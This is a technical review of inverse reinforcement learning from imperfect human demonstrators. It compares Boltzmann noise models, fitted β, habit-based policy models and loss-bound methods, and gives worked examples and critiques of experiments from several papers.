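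The evidence is weaker than this sounds, because the significance test treats the 47.5% as exact even though it comes from only 40 people. If we also allow for chance in that figure, the difference from the Boltzmann prediction is no longer significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.08).

Near copies also distort what a robot infers from a demonstration. When a person's route has many close neighbours, any reward that favours it also favours them, so the Boltzmann model treats the demonstration as weak evidence. A route through a narrow gap counts as strong evidence because few other routes resemble it, so the layout of the room affects how much the robot learns about the person.

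Bobu and colleagues also had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, with instructions such as keeping it away from a laptop. An arm has too many possible movements to list, so the robot compares each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. Ideally, its conclusion shouldn't depend on which sample it draws. On the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions across samples than the Boltzmann model did when each sample had 10 to 100 alternatives, and the difference disappeared at 300.

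However, when they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was the more consistent of the two on small samples. They attribute this to the model relying mainly on the few demonstrations with unusual routes. That would make its conclusions stable but not necessarily correct. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment can't show which model was more accurate.

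### Measuring β instead of assuming it

LESS still needs a value for β, and many researchers had simply used 1. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether β was worth measuring. They simulated people in grid worlds where the colours of the squares determine the reward. The simulated people gave three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and emergency stops, which cut a robot's trajectory short.

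For each kind of feedback, they fitted β by maximum likelihood to five responses under each of four known rewards. They then collected five responses under an unknown reward, inferred that reward from among 1,000 candidates, and calculated how much a robot would lose by acting on the result. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β gave much better results than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true β.

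Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. To see why, suppose a robot initially considers two candidate rewards equally likely. Under the correct one, taking a detour around a laptop is worth 4 units more than carrying coffee over it, while under the other, the detour is worth 0.1 units less. The person has a β of 0.5 and takes the detour four times out of five.

| β that the robot assumes | Odds after five choices |
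|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.3 to 1 for the correct reward |
| 0.5 (the true value) | 2.5 to 1 for the correct reward |
| 5 | 6 million to 1 for the wrong reward |

At β = 5, someone who gained 4 units from the detour would almost never skip it, so one mistake outweighs four good choices as evidence. If β is too low, the robot favours the correct reward but remains unsure. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

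They also argue that a low β is safe when the person never makes mistakes, because the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes. The proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. With the denominator included, doubling every difference in reward makes perfect choices more probable, so the true reward is not generally a maximum-likelihood estimate.

The simulations are better evidence for erring toward a low β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four values of β in grid worlds, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 repetitions. It also finds that slightly underestimating β is better than overestimating it, though the effect of a wrong β depends on the amount of data.

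Assuming a low β can still do harm when the robot chooses which questions to ask. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people whose comparisons were precise (β = 10) but whose demonstrations were almost random (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed a β of 1 for both underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons and asked for the wrong kind of feedback.

Even when β is the same for both, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations if the person is noisy, but less informative if the person is careful. A noisy demonstrator picks from every possible trajectory, and most of these may reveal nothing about what the robot is trying to learn. In a comparison, the robot can offer two informative trajectories.

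Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared mostly about the most intense moments. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied from one reward to another, so a value measured on known rewards didn't carry over to the unknown one. Extreme short-sightedness was also a problem, because the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour well, but about equally well for every candidate reward.

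Ghosal and colleagues tested real people in a study with only seven participants, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. They fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. The fitted β was better than the default for demonstrations, and better still when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. Fitting β made no difference for comparisons alone, because people answered almost perfectly.

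The experimenters had deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery, so the result shows that measuring β helps when a task is unusually hard, but not how far β = 1 is from the right value in ordinary tasks. The method also requires people to pursue a goal the experimenter gives them, and they may be more or less careful with their own goals.

Later researchers have assigned different values of β within one person's data. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot first collects ordinary demonstrations, in which people may overlook some aspects of the task. It then asks for more that focus on those aspects, and uses a separate β for each set. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* adjusts β for comparisons between AI outputs to give the less trustworthy ones less weight. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposed a β that varies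 from state to state, but did not run the planned experiments.

### Habits and independent slips

A Boltzmann model assumes that errors are independent, whatever the value of β. If the reward is known, the model predicts the next action from the current state alone, regardless of what the person did earlier. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that real people are more consistent than this because of habits, muscle memory or fixed misconceptions.

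Their example is a commuter with three routes to work, A, B and C, worth 4, 5 and 1. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives route B a 72% probability. If the commuter takes route A four days in a row, which has a probability of about 0.5% under the model, the model still gives route B a 72% probability on the fifth day.

Laidlaw and Dragan put the Boltzmann distribution over policies instead:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy).

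This gives an initial belief that favours good policies. By Bayes' theorem, each action the observer sees then raises the probability of the policies that make that action likely. After four days on route A, the model assigns a 73% probability to route A on the fifth day.

The difference between habits and independent slips grows with the length of the task. In a hypothetical year of 250 working days, each commuter in one group chooses a route every morning with the Boltzmann probabilities. Each commuter in a second group chooses once, with the same probabilities, and keeps to that route all year. On any single day the groups look identical, and both lose an average of about 80 units over the year compared with always taking route B.

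In the first group, nearly everyone's loss is close to that average, with a standard deviation of about 10. In the second group, 72% of people lose nothing, 27% lose 250 and about 1% lose 1,000, so the standard deviation is about 153. The spread of total losses grows in proportion to the number of days if slips are habits, but only with the square root of that number if they are independent.

An observer who doesn't know the reward is at even greater risk of error. If somebody takes route A for 250 days, the independent model assigns this a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁴⁴ under the true reward. Any candidate reward that makes route A the best will fit far better, and every further day makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer. But if the person chose once and kept to that choice, the whole year is evidence of a single choice, which has a probability of 27% under the true reward.

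The optimality fraction does not depend on whether errors repeat. If staying at home is worth nothing and counts as zero competence, always taking route A gives a fraction of 0.8. An observer who assumes the fraction is at least 0.8 will keep the true reward in the feasible set, however long the person keeps taking route A.

Calculating a distribution over all policies is much harder than calculating a Boltzmann policy. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that receives the current state and a list of random numbers. Each list produces a different policy, and training rewards the network for policies that are successful and varied. A second network learns from thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action from their earlier ones. None of this requires human data if the reward is known.

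They tested the model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen, although it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person. It did best where people repeated a mistake, such as returning to the same position several times and making the same poor move, which the ordinary model never learned to expect.

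This is strong evidence against independent errors, at least in Overcooked. It fits the finding that Maia-3 predicts chess moves better when it sees the previous positions. However, the scoring method penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a Boltzmann model with a lower β might have done somewhat better.

The evidence that the model improves teamwork is less direct. Laidlaw and Dragan trained artificial partners to play with humans simulated by each model, then tested them with a separate simulated human. Partners based on the new model did better than those based on the ordinary one. But partners that could remember the human's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, so the gain may have come from practising with a wide variety of players rather than from adapting to a particular one.

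Laidlaw and Dragan left inferring rewards with their model to future work. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers people's intentions from a few demonstrations, using Boltzmann noise at two levels. In its model, a person first chooses a plan, with better plans more likely, and then carries it out imperfectly. A poor plan affects the rest of the demonstration, unlike a clumsy movement.

### Which errors leave the inferred preferences intact

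No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters which mistakes are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) identify these for an observer with unlimited data. Their strict standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while their looser standard requires only that both rewards have the same optimal policies.

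They prove that, under the strict standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only one kind of mistake, a wrong value of β, which just rescales the inferred reward. Even this holds only if the person's β is the same in every state. Suppose somebody makes one decision each day at home, with 1 unit at stake, and one at work, with 2 units at stake. They are careful at home (β = 2) and tired at work (β = 0.5). The observer can detect only β multiplied by the stake, which is 2 at home and 1 at work. An observer who assumes a single β will conclude that the decision at home matters twice as much as the one at work, when it matters half as much.

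This observer still knows the better option in each decision, so it meets the looser standard. Its mistake would show only if the person could get just one of the two decisions right and asked which to get wrong. The commuter with a habit of taking route A is a worse case, because the best action isn't the most frequent one and the observer fails even the looser standard.

Other common models are less robust. A model that assumes perfect behaviour isn't robust to any mistake under either standard. The maximum-causal-entropy model is robust under the strict standard only to mistakes in its own noise parameter, so confusing it with the Boltzmann model can make the ranking wrong.

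Almost no model is robust to a mistake about the discount factor or about how actions lead to new states. Suppose a person takes 100 today instead of 150 in five years. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the later payment is worth about 89 today, so the choice makes sense. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and perfect choice will conclude that the later payment would be worth no more than about 105 to this person when it arrives, mistaking impatience for a lack of interest in the money.

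Mistakes of this kind are likely. Skalse and Abate note in their later work that most IRL methods assume a constant discount factor, while much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically and are most impatient about short delays.

### Small errors in the model of the person

Hong and colleagues studied how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model of the person is slightly wrong. They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more.

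Their worst-case theorem shows that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of observed actions, a hypothetical person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, yet the observer's estimate of that person's reward is wrong by more than 70% of the largest possible error.

The construction relies on an odd coincidence, in which the observer happens to see the one action where the model fails. Suppose a person sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and the observer wants to know which end they prefer. The observer sees one setting, 0.9, and infers a preference for the high end. In fact the person prefers the low end but is unusually drawn to settings very close to 0.9. If that range is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, so a model that omits it is almost perfect.

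Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, and prove a more hopeful result for smoother behaviour:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the model.

The average divergence covers only the states the person visits. The constant c is larger when people's action probabilities respond more sharply to the reward. The result requires, roughly, that an action that loses popularity as a reward rises never regains it as the reward rises further. Many kinds of behaviour meet this condition, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which it fails.

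The guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows. If the person has false beliefs about how the world works, the bound on the divergence is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)². Moving from a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.99, or roughly from 10 steps to 100, makes it a hundred times as large. For a short-sighted person, the bound is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [ (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂) ],

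where γ₁ is the discount factor that the observer assumes and γ₂ is the person's own. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, this comes to 720, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

In experiments, the errors were smaller than this suggests. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a network to imitate them. An observer then had to infer where the pad was. People misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, so assuming near-perfect steering would lead to the wrong location. The error shrank steadily as more of the human behaviour was blended into the observer's model, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the location.

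These results are compatible with those of Skalse and Abate because the two groups study different problems. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, and in Lunar Lander the reward depends on only one unknown number. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, so a wrong discount factor leaves many incorrect rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly. They acknowledge that some of their negative results can disappear when the observer knows more about the form of the reward. An observer who knows that the goal is to reach some landing pad can therefore use a cruder model of people than an observer who has no idea what they want.

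### A separate β for each demonstrator

Robots often learn from several people of different skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator i a precision βᵢ and an error εᵢ in what they try to achieve. Demonstrator i then behaves as a noisy maximiser of

shared reward + εᵢ.

The method estimates all these quantities together by maximum likelihood, with no prior information about who is skilled. At each step, it adjusts the shared reward to reduce the gap between what the demonstrators did and what the model predicts, weighting each person's gap by βᵢ so that more precise people have more influence. It lowers a person's βᵢ if the model's predicted behaviour earns more reward than the person did. The same balance between observed and predicted averages determined β for Anna and Ben.

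Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL treats everyone's demonstrations as coming from one person. Beliaev and Pedarsani show that a robot that learns this way can do only as well as the average demonstrator. In their grid-world simulations, with five demonstrators at a time, estimating each demonstrator separately improved the robot's performance by an average of 30%. In the Lunar Lander simulation, with imprecise and misguided demonstrators, their method scored 28% higher than the best demonstrator, while a standard method scored 32% lower. When all the demonstrators were good, the two methods did equally well.

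They also combined simulated expert play of two Atari games with recordings of skilled human players. On this data, their method scored 910 in *Space Invaders* and 9,336 in *Qbert*, compared with 755 and 8,182 for the standard method. The human recordings had different colours and timing from the game the robot played, and robots trained only on them did very badly. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the method handles mismatched data than of how well it measures human skill.

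High scores also don't prove that the robot has learned what people want. The likelihood would be just as high if the shared reward were zero and each person had a private goal, so Beliaev and Pedarsani add a penalty for large values of εᵢ. They don't guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

The penalty leads to wrong inferences when people err in the same direction. If every demonstrator underestimates gravity, the explanation with the smallest penalty is that they all want to land short of the pad, so the method treats the mistake as part of the shared goal. Chetty faced the same difficulty with workers who all ignored a tax cut. Adding demonstrators only helps average out errors that differ from person to person.

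### A shorter horizon than the true one

An observer must also decide how far ahead to assume that people look. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found that when data is scarce, assuming a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better results, even though Skalse and Abate found wrong discount factors very harmful.

They assume an expert who acts perfectly and whose discount factor is γ₀. The observer learns a reward from N of the expert's actions and plans with a discount factor γ. With high probability, the loss from following this plan instead of the expert's is at most

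[ 2R / (1 − γ)² ] × √( ln(K|S|/2δ) / (2N) ) + R(γ₀ − γ) / [ (1 − γ₀)(1 − γ) ],

where R is the largest reward, |S| is the number of states, K is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The left-hand part comes from having too little data to learn the reward, and it shrinks as γ falls. The right-hand part comes from planning too short-sightedly, and it grows as γ falls. Some value of γ below γ₀ can therefore give the smallest total.

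Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to K, which they say falls to 1 when γ = 0. This seems wrong if the reward can be any function of states and actions. At γ = 0 the expert takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and we can make any policy optimal by choosing suitable rewards. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² still shrinks as γ falls, so the trade-off remains, but the explanation in terms of simpler policies works only if the reward is restricted in some way.

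The experiments don't depend on that explanation. Xu and colleagues tested two algorithms on four grid-based tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in every task and for every amount of data. They could also find a good discount factor without knowing the true one by learning from 80% of the expert's actions and checking the predictions on the other 20%.

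This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because copying an expert is easier than learning what the expert wants. A reward learned with too short a horizon may reproduce the expert's actions only when the robot also plans with that horizon. If the robot uses the reward to plan further ahead, or in a different environment, it may act quite differently from the expert. Checking predictions on held-out actions can't reveal this, since those actions come from the original task.

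## Imperfect demonstrators: a bound on their loss against a fitted noise level

Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate each demonstrator's precision from the data. An observer can instead set a limit in advance on how much utility a demonstrator may be losing, and keep every reward function under which the loss stays within that limit. This is the optimality-fraction model in its absolute form. It requires someone to supply the limit, but it doesn't require a formula for how people choose.

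### A prior belief about optimality

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf built both kinds of model in 2011. In their softmax model, the observer draws a candidate reward and a value of β from prior distributions, calculates the resulting policy, and then calculates the probability of the observed actions under that policy. The observer repeats this many times and weights each draw by its probability to estimate the reward.

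Their alternative starts from the behaviour instead of the reward:

1. Combine a prior over policies with the demonstrations, and sample a number of policies that the demonstrator may be following.
2. Calculate how much each sampled policy would lose under each candidate reward, taking the worst starting state. The results form a loss matrix, with a row for each policy and a column for each reward.
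3. Choose a prior for ε, such as an exponential distribution, which makes small shortfalls more likely than large ones.
4. For each possible ε, divide its prior probability among the rewards whose loss is below ε. Add up each reward's shares and average them over the sampled policies.

Suppose one sampled policy loses 0, 0.5 and 2 under three candidate rewards. With an exponential prior of rate 1 on ε, the probability that ε is below 0.5 is 39%, and all of it goes to the first reward. The first two rewards equally share the 47% probability that ε is between 0.5 and 2, and all three equally share the remaining 14%. The resulting weights are 67%, 28% and 5%.

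A reward that makes everything equally good would also have a loss of 0, so it would get as much weight as any other candidate. The softmax model avoids this problem. It predicts random choice under such a reward, so purposeful behaviour is strong evidence against that reward.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared the two models on a chain of five states, with a demonstrator that took a random action 1% of the time. When the demonstration was long, the optimality model consistently did better than simply imitating the demonstrator, while the softmax model improved slowly. This is because the softmax model samples rewards without using the data, so nearly every sample is very improbable given a long demonstration, whereas the optimality model samples from policies that already fit the data.

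The result is about the efficiency of a simple algorithm, and it doesn't show that a limit on loss describes demonstrators better than softmax noise does. The other experiment, on randomly generated tasks, used softmax demonstrators and tested only the softmax model.

The optimality model is also hard to use when the list of candidate rewards is long or infinite. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) faced this problem in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, which extends both models to tasks whose rules the observer doesn't know. They still assumed an ε-optimal demonstrator but simplified the calculation by letting one set of parameters determine both the action values and a softmax policy. This change removes ε and turns the optimality model into a noise model.

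Their demonstrators played blackjack and crossed a grid optimally, so only their tic-tac-toe test had an imperfect demonstrator. That demonstrator used the strategy that is best against a perfect opponent, but its opponent moved at random. Both of their methods learned to do better than the demonstrator against random opponents without ever losing to a perfect one, whereas a maximum-entropy method only matched the demonstrator. Since both methods use softmax policies, this is evidence for allowing errors in general rather than for bounding the demonstrator's loss.

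### Adding imperfect experts to a perfect one

An optimal demonstrator shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) gives the example of a 16-by-16 room where the even rows are better than the odd ones, but the optimal policy doesn't reveal this. A demonstrator who takes a worse action can supply the missing information if the observer knows how much that demonstrator loses.

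*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who sees one optimal expert and several suboptimal ones, each with a known limit on their loss. Suppose actions A and B have rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal expert takes A, and a second expert takes B. The optimal expert's choice implies only that A is at least as good as B, which is true for half of all possible pairs of rewards. If the second expert loses at most 0.2, A can be at most 0.2 better than B, which leaves 18% of all pairs.

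The second expert adds no information if they behave exactly like the first, or if the limit on their loss is no lower than the maximum possible loss. Rare mistakes are also uninformative. If an expert loses at most 0.1 in some state, an action they always take there can be at most 0.1 worse than the best one, but an action they take 1% of the time could be up to 10 worse. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no action can be more than 10 worse than another anyway, so the observer learns nothing about how bad the rare action is.

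Poiani and colleagues prove that using this extra information never requires less data than learning from the optimal expert alone, and that it can require much more when the other experts rarely take some of their actions.

### Many imperfect demonstrators and no perfect one

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of an optimal expert in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. The observer has K demonstrators and a declared limit εₖ on the loss of each, and keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss is within its limit.

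They describe each policy by its occupancy d, the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. The shares add up to 1, so the policy's utility is an average of the rewards weighted by these shares, written r·d. Demonstrator k's constraint is then

(highest r·d of any policy) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ.

To fix the scale, rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1 over all combinations of state and action.

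The constraint seems to require solving the whole task again for each candidate reward. Kim and colleagues avoid this with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It looks for a reward r and a number v(s) for each state that satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ × (expected v of the next state), for every state and action

(1 − γ) × (average v of the starting states) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ, for every demonstrator.

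The first line guarantees that v(s) is at least the best attainable utility from s, and the lowest v that satisfies it equals that utility. So if some v satisfies both lines, each demonstrator's loss is within its limit. The same v works for every demonstrator because the best attainable utility depends on the reward and not on who is acting. A grid with 400 squares and five actions needs 2,400 unknowns, one for each of the 2,000 rewards and 400 values.

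Adding a demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can shrink but never grow. It shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's loss would exceed their declared limit under some reward still in the set. With a noise model, by contrast, new data can move the estimate in any direction.

Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees shrinkage. A reward that has the same value on every combination of state and action the earlier demonstrators covered, and is zero elsewhere, makes all of them optimal, so it is in the feasible set. If they covered N combinations and the newcomer spends a share α of their time on other combinations, the newcomer loses α/N under this reward. Any declared limit below α/N therefore rules it out. For N = 400 and α = 0.2, the limit has to be below 0.0005. Kim and colleagues used a much looser limit of 0.1 in their experiments, so any shrinkage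 there has to come from the exact condition.

### Two guarantees of recovery

Ideally, the truly optimal policy would be optimal under every reward left in the set. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the largest loss that any of these rewards assigns to that policy. Both of their guarantees assume that the declared limits are correct and so don't exclude the rewards the observer is looking for.

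The first guarantee applies when the demonstrators are collectively close to optimal. For any weighted mixture of them,

error ≤ (total difference between the mixture's occupancy and the optimal one) + (average limit in the mixture).

Under any feasible reward, the mixture loses at most its average limit, and a policy that behaves almost like the mixture can't lose much more. If their occupancies differ by 0.05 in total and the average limit is 0.02, the policy loses at most 0.07.

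The second guarantee doesn't require anyone to be close to optimal. Take a wrong reward r̃, under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. Suppose there is also a reference reward r′ that makes the optimal policy optimal, and a demonstrator k whose loss under r′ is within δ of their limit. Writing d\* for the optimal occupancy,

k's loss under r̃ = (optimal policy's loss under r̃) + (r̃ − r′)·(d\* − dₖ) + (k's loss under r′).

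The first term is more than δ and the last is at least εₖ − δ. If the middle term isn't negative, the total exceeds εₖ, so demonstrator k's constraint rules out r̃. When some demonstrator does this for every such wrong reward, the error is at most δ.

Kim and colleagues describe this as a requirement for sufficient coverage, but it is stricter than that suggests. The middle term can be positive only if the optimal policy does better than demonstrator k under both the wrong reward and the reference reward. Every wrong reward must therefore make some demonstrator look even worse relative to the optimal policy than the reference reward does. The limits must also be nearly exact, since a demonstrator whose loss is well below its limit rules out few wrong rewards.

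Twenty specialists can cover every good action and still fail this test. Suppose a task consists of 20 equally frequent choices between taking a portal and walking. The portal is always better by the same amount, and each specialist takes a different portal and walks the other 19 times. Each specialist therefore makes 19 mistakes under the true reward, but only one under the opposite reward, where walking is always better by that amount. Any limits loose enough to admit the true reward also admit the opposite one, even though its optimal policy makes the wrong choice every time.

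### Where maximum entropy stays wrong

Kim and colleagues compare their method with a maximum-entropy model that pools all the demonstrators and gives each a fixed β. They state in Proposition 3.9 that this model can be badly wrong even when the first guarantee makes their own method's error as small as we like.

The proof uses a single choice between two actions, the first of which is better. A good demonstrator takes the first action nearly every time and has a low declared limit. Some bad demonstrators always take the second action and have a limit of 1, the largest possible loss. These limits of 1 rule out no rewards, so the bounds method in effect ignores the bad demonstrators. If the good demonstrator takes the first action 95% of the time and has a limit of 0.05, the second action can be better than the first by at most about 0.053 under any feasible reward.

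The maximum-entropy model includes everyone's choices, so enough bad demonstrators will outweigh the good one. If every β is 1, two bad demonstrators are enough for the second action to come out ahead by at least 0.5. Setting β to 10 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the bad ones raises the number needed, but the formula in the proof shows that 204 are always enough.

The proposition depends on giving the bad demonstrators a positive β. A declared limit of 1 means the observer knows nothing about their competence, and the natural equivalent in the Boltzmann model is β = 0, which removes them from the calculation. The bounds method succeeds here because someone has specified which demonstrators to trust.

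Fitting β from the data would make matters worse in this example, because the bad demonstrators are perfectly consistent. Suppose one good and one bad demonstrator make equally many choices. If the second action is better, the bad demonstrator fits perfectly with an infinite β and the good one looks random. If the first is better, the bad demonstrator looks random and the good one fits slightly less than perfectly. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the second action even with only one bad demonstrator.

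The proposition also covers methods that learn from rankings of demonstrators, but its example for them is less convincing. The example compares one good and two middling demonstrators with a bad one, but omits the comparisons between the good one and the middling ones. Adding those two comparisons corrects the inferred reward.

### Rewards that make everyone look competent

The all-equal reward stays in the feasible set no matter how many demonstrators the observer adds, because nobody loses anything under it. It is useless for choosing actions, as are rewards that are nearly equal everywhere, so the observer needs another criterion to exclude them.

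Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, consider an observer who knows both a lower and an upper limit on the demonstrator's loss. Any lower limit above zero excludes the all-equal reward, but to set one, the observer must be certain that the demonstrator makes mistakes that matter.

Kim and colleagues suggest three other remedies. An observer who knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by some margin can add this as a further constraint. The observer can also require that actions no demonstrator took be worse than the best action by some margin, which assumes that the demonstrators have collectively tried everything worth doing.

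The third remedy, which they use in their experiments, is to choose a baseline policy that is known to be bad, such as acting at random, and select the feasible reward that maximises

r·(average demonstrator's occupancy − baseline's occupancy).

An all-equal reward scores zero on this measure, so the method avoids it whenever a feasible reward separates the demonstrators from the baseline. The method therefore uses a baseline, as an optimality fraction does, and here the baseline helps determine which reward the observer infers.

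Selecting a single reward also avoids the need to describe the whole feasible set, a task that is impractical in large problems. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the set can require observing the demonstrator in every state, even in tasks with a simple linear structure. They propose scoring each reward by how much the demonstrator would lose under it. Somebody who chooses a muffin over cake loses only 0.01 if muffins are worth 0.99 and cake is worth 1, so that reward is nearly compatible with the choice. They lose 1 if muffins are worth 0 and cake is worth 1, so that reward is much less compatible. A set that contains only perfectly compatible rewards excludes both.

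### Portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20×20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each leading from one square to another. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal walks as if it weren't there. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and the results are averages over 20 random maps.

| | Bounds, 1 demonstrator | Bounds, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
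|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator k knows the first k portals | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Demonstrator k knows only portal k | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The numbers are the loss of the policy that is optimal under the inferred reward. When the demonstrators are specialists, adding more of them barely reduces the maximum-entropy model's error but cuts the bounds method's error by almost 90%.

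A robot's owner would want to know how much a robot that follows the inferred reward would lose under the true one. Kim and colleagues measure the reverse, so the all-equal reward would get a perfect score of zero. The selection rule works against such rewards, but the reported errors can't show how well it succeeded.

The guarantees don't fully explain the results either. Every demonstrator, including the one who knew all 20 portals, had a declared limit of 0.1, so the first guarantee can never bound the error below 0.1. The selection rule must therefore have contributed to the error of 0.002. Kim and colleagues say that the second guarantee predicts the result for specialists, but the example with 20 separate choices shows that covering every portal isn't enough to meet its condition. A more likely explanation is that the choices in the grid are linked. Portals are useful because they lead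 to the goal sooner, so an observer who knows the map and infers a reward for reaching the goal will value all of them correctly.

Their second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each answer is a sequence of one to five calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others. The experiment tested whether the trained model scored a correct answer higher than the same answer with one wrong tool name.

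The bounds method passed this test 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Its average win rate was 0.702, compared with 0.323 for maximum entropy. Kim and colleagues compare the maximum entropy rate with 0.5, which they say a constant reward would score. But their formula counts only strict wins, so a constant reward would score 0, and guessing would score 0.5.

The bounds method had an advantage over the maximum-entropy model because its baseline was the correct answer with every tool name replaced by "unknown". Across five demonstrators, each line has the correct name once and "unknown" four times, while the baseline always has "unknown". Subtracting the baseline leaves a positive weight on the correct name and an equal negative weight on "unknown". The selection rule therefore favours correct tools before any limit on loss is applied. Neither experiment includes a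 run that keeps the baseline and drops the limits, so we can't tell how much the limits contributed.

The maximum-entropy result is also suspiciously low. The demonstrators write either the correct tool or "unknown", never a wrong tool. With all five demonstrators in the data, a well-fitted Boltzmann model should rank the correct name above a wrong one, whatever its β. A win rate so far below 0.5 more likely comes from how the baseline was implemented or how the language model generalised than from the Boltzmann assumption.

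### Who sets the limits?

The method assumes the limits on loss are known, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unavailable in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while checking the results on separate data. A limit chosen this way sets how much error to allow, much as β does.

We can't find the right limit from the demonstrations alone, because a reward that is equal everywhere fits them with a limit of zero. Chetty could calculate the smallest loss consistent with the tax studies only because he had assumed a form for people's preferences. Limits that are too low exclude the true reward from the feasible set, while limits that are too high let in rewards under which the truly optimal policy scores badly.

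Other researchers try to infer expertise without declared limits. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a method that learns to score unlabelled demonstrations from people of unknown skill, and reports that it works especially well when skill is low. However, the method learns a policy rather than a reward.

### Would a fitted β have narrowed the gap?

Kim and colleagues set β to 1 for every demonstrator in both experiments. They cite Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, which estimates β for each demonstrator, but did not run it. With β fixed at 1 and no private errors, that method reduces to standard maximum-entropy IRL, so the experiments' baseline is the approach that Beliaev and Pedarsani set out to improve.

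Setting β to 1 would do no harm if the rewards could be scaled up to compensate, but in the grid they have to add up to 1. Suppose all the reward is on the goal square, split evenly among the five actions, and a person who reaches the goal keeps collecting reward there. Ten steps away, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 is only about 1.26 times as likely to step towards the goal as away from it. The demonstrators in the experiment hardly ever stepped away, so the baseline modelled purposeful people as moving almost at random.

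For a β close to zero, the maximum-entropy model has a simple form. The logarithm of an action's probability is then approximately a constant plus β times the action's advantage over acting at random. By the performance-difference identity, the average advantage is the demonstrator's utility minus that of random behaviour. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the reward that maximises

r·(average demonstrator's occupancy − random policy's occupancy).

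This is Kim and colleagues' selection rule with random behaviour as the baseline and no limits on loss. If β = 1 is as low in the grid as the example suggests, the experiment nearly compares their method with and without its limits. The result would then be stronger evidence that the limits are useful than that they work better than a well-chosen β.

The result for 20 demonstrators of increasing skill supports the same conclusion. The last demonstrator is optimal but loses 0.330 on average under the reward that maximum entropy inferred, more than three times the declared limit. The bounds method rejects such rewards, but the baseline had no information that the demonstrators were this competent. A fairer comparison would choose β so that the model's predicted loss matches the declared limit. A single higher β, fitted or chosen in this way, would probably have narrowed the gap in the grid,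 though nobody has measured by how much.

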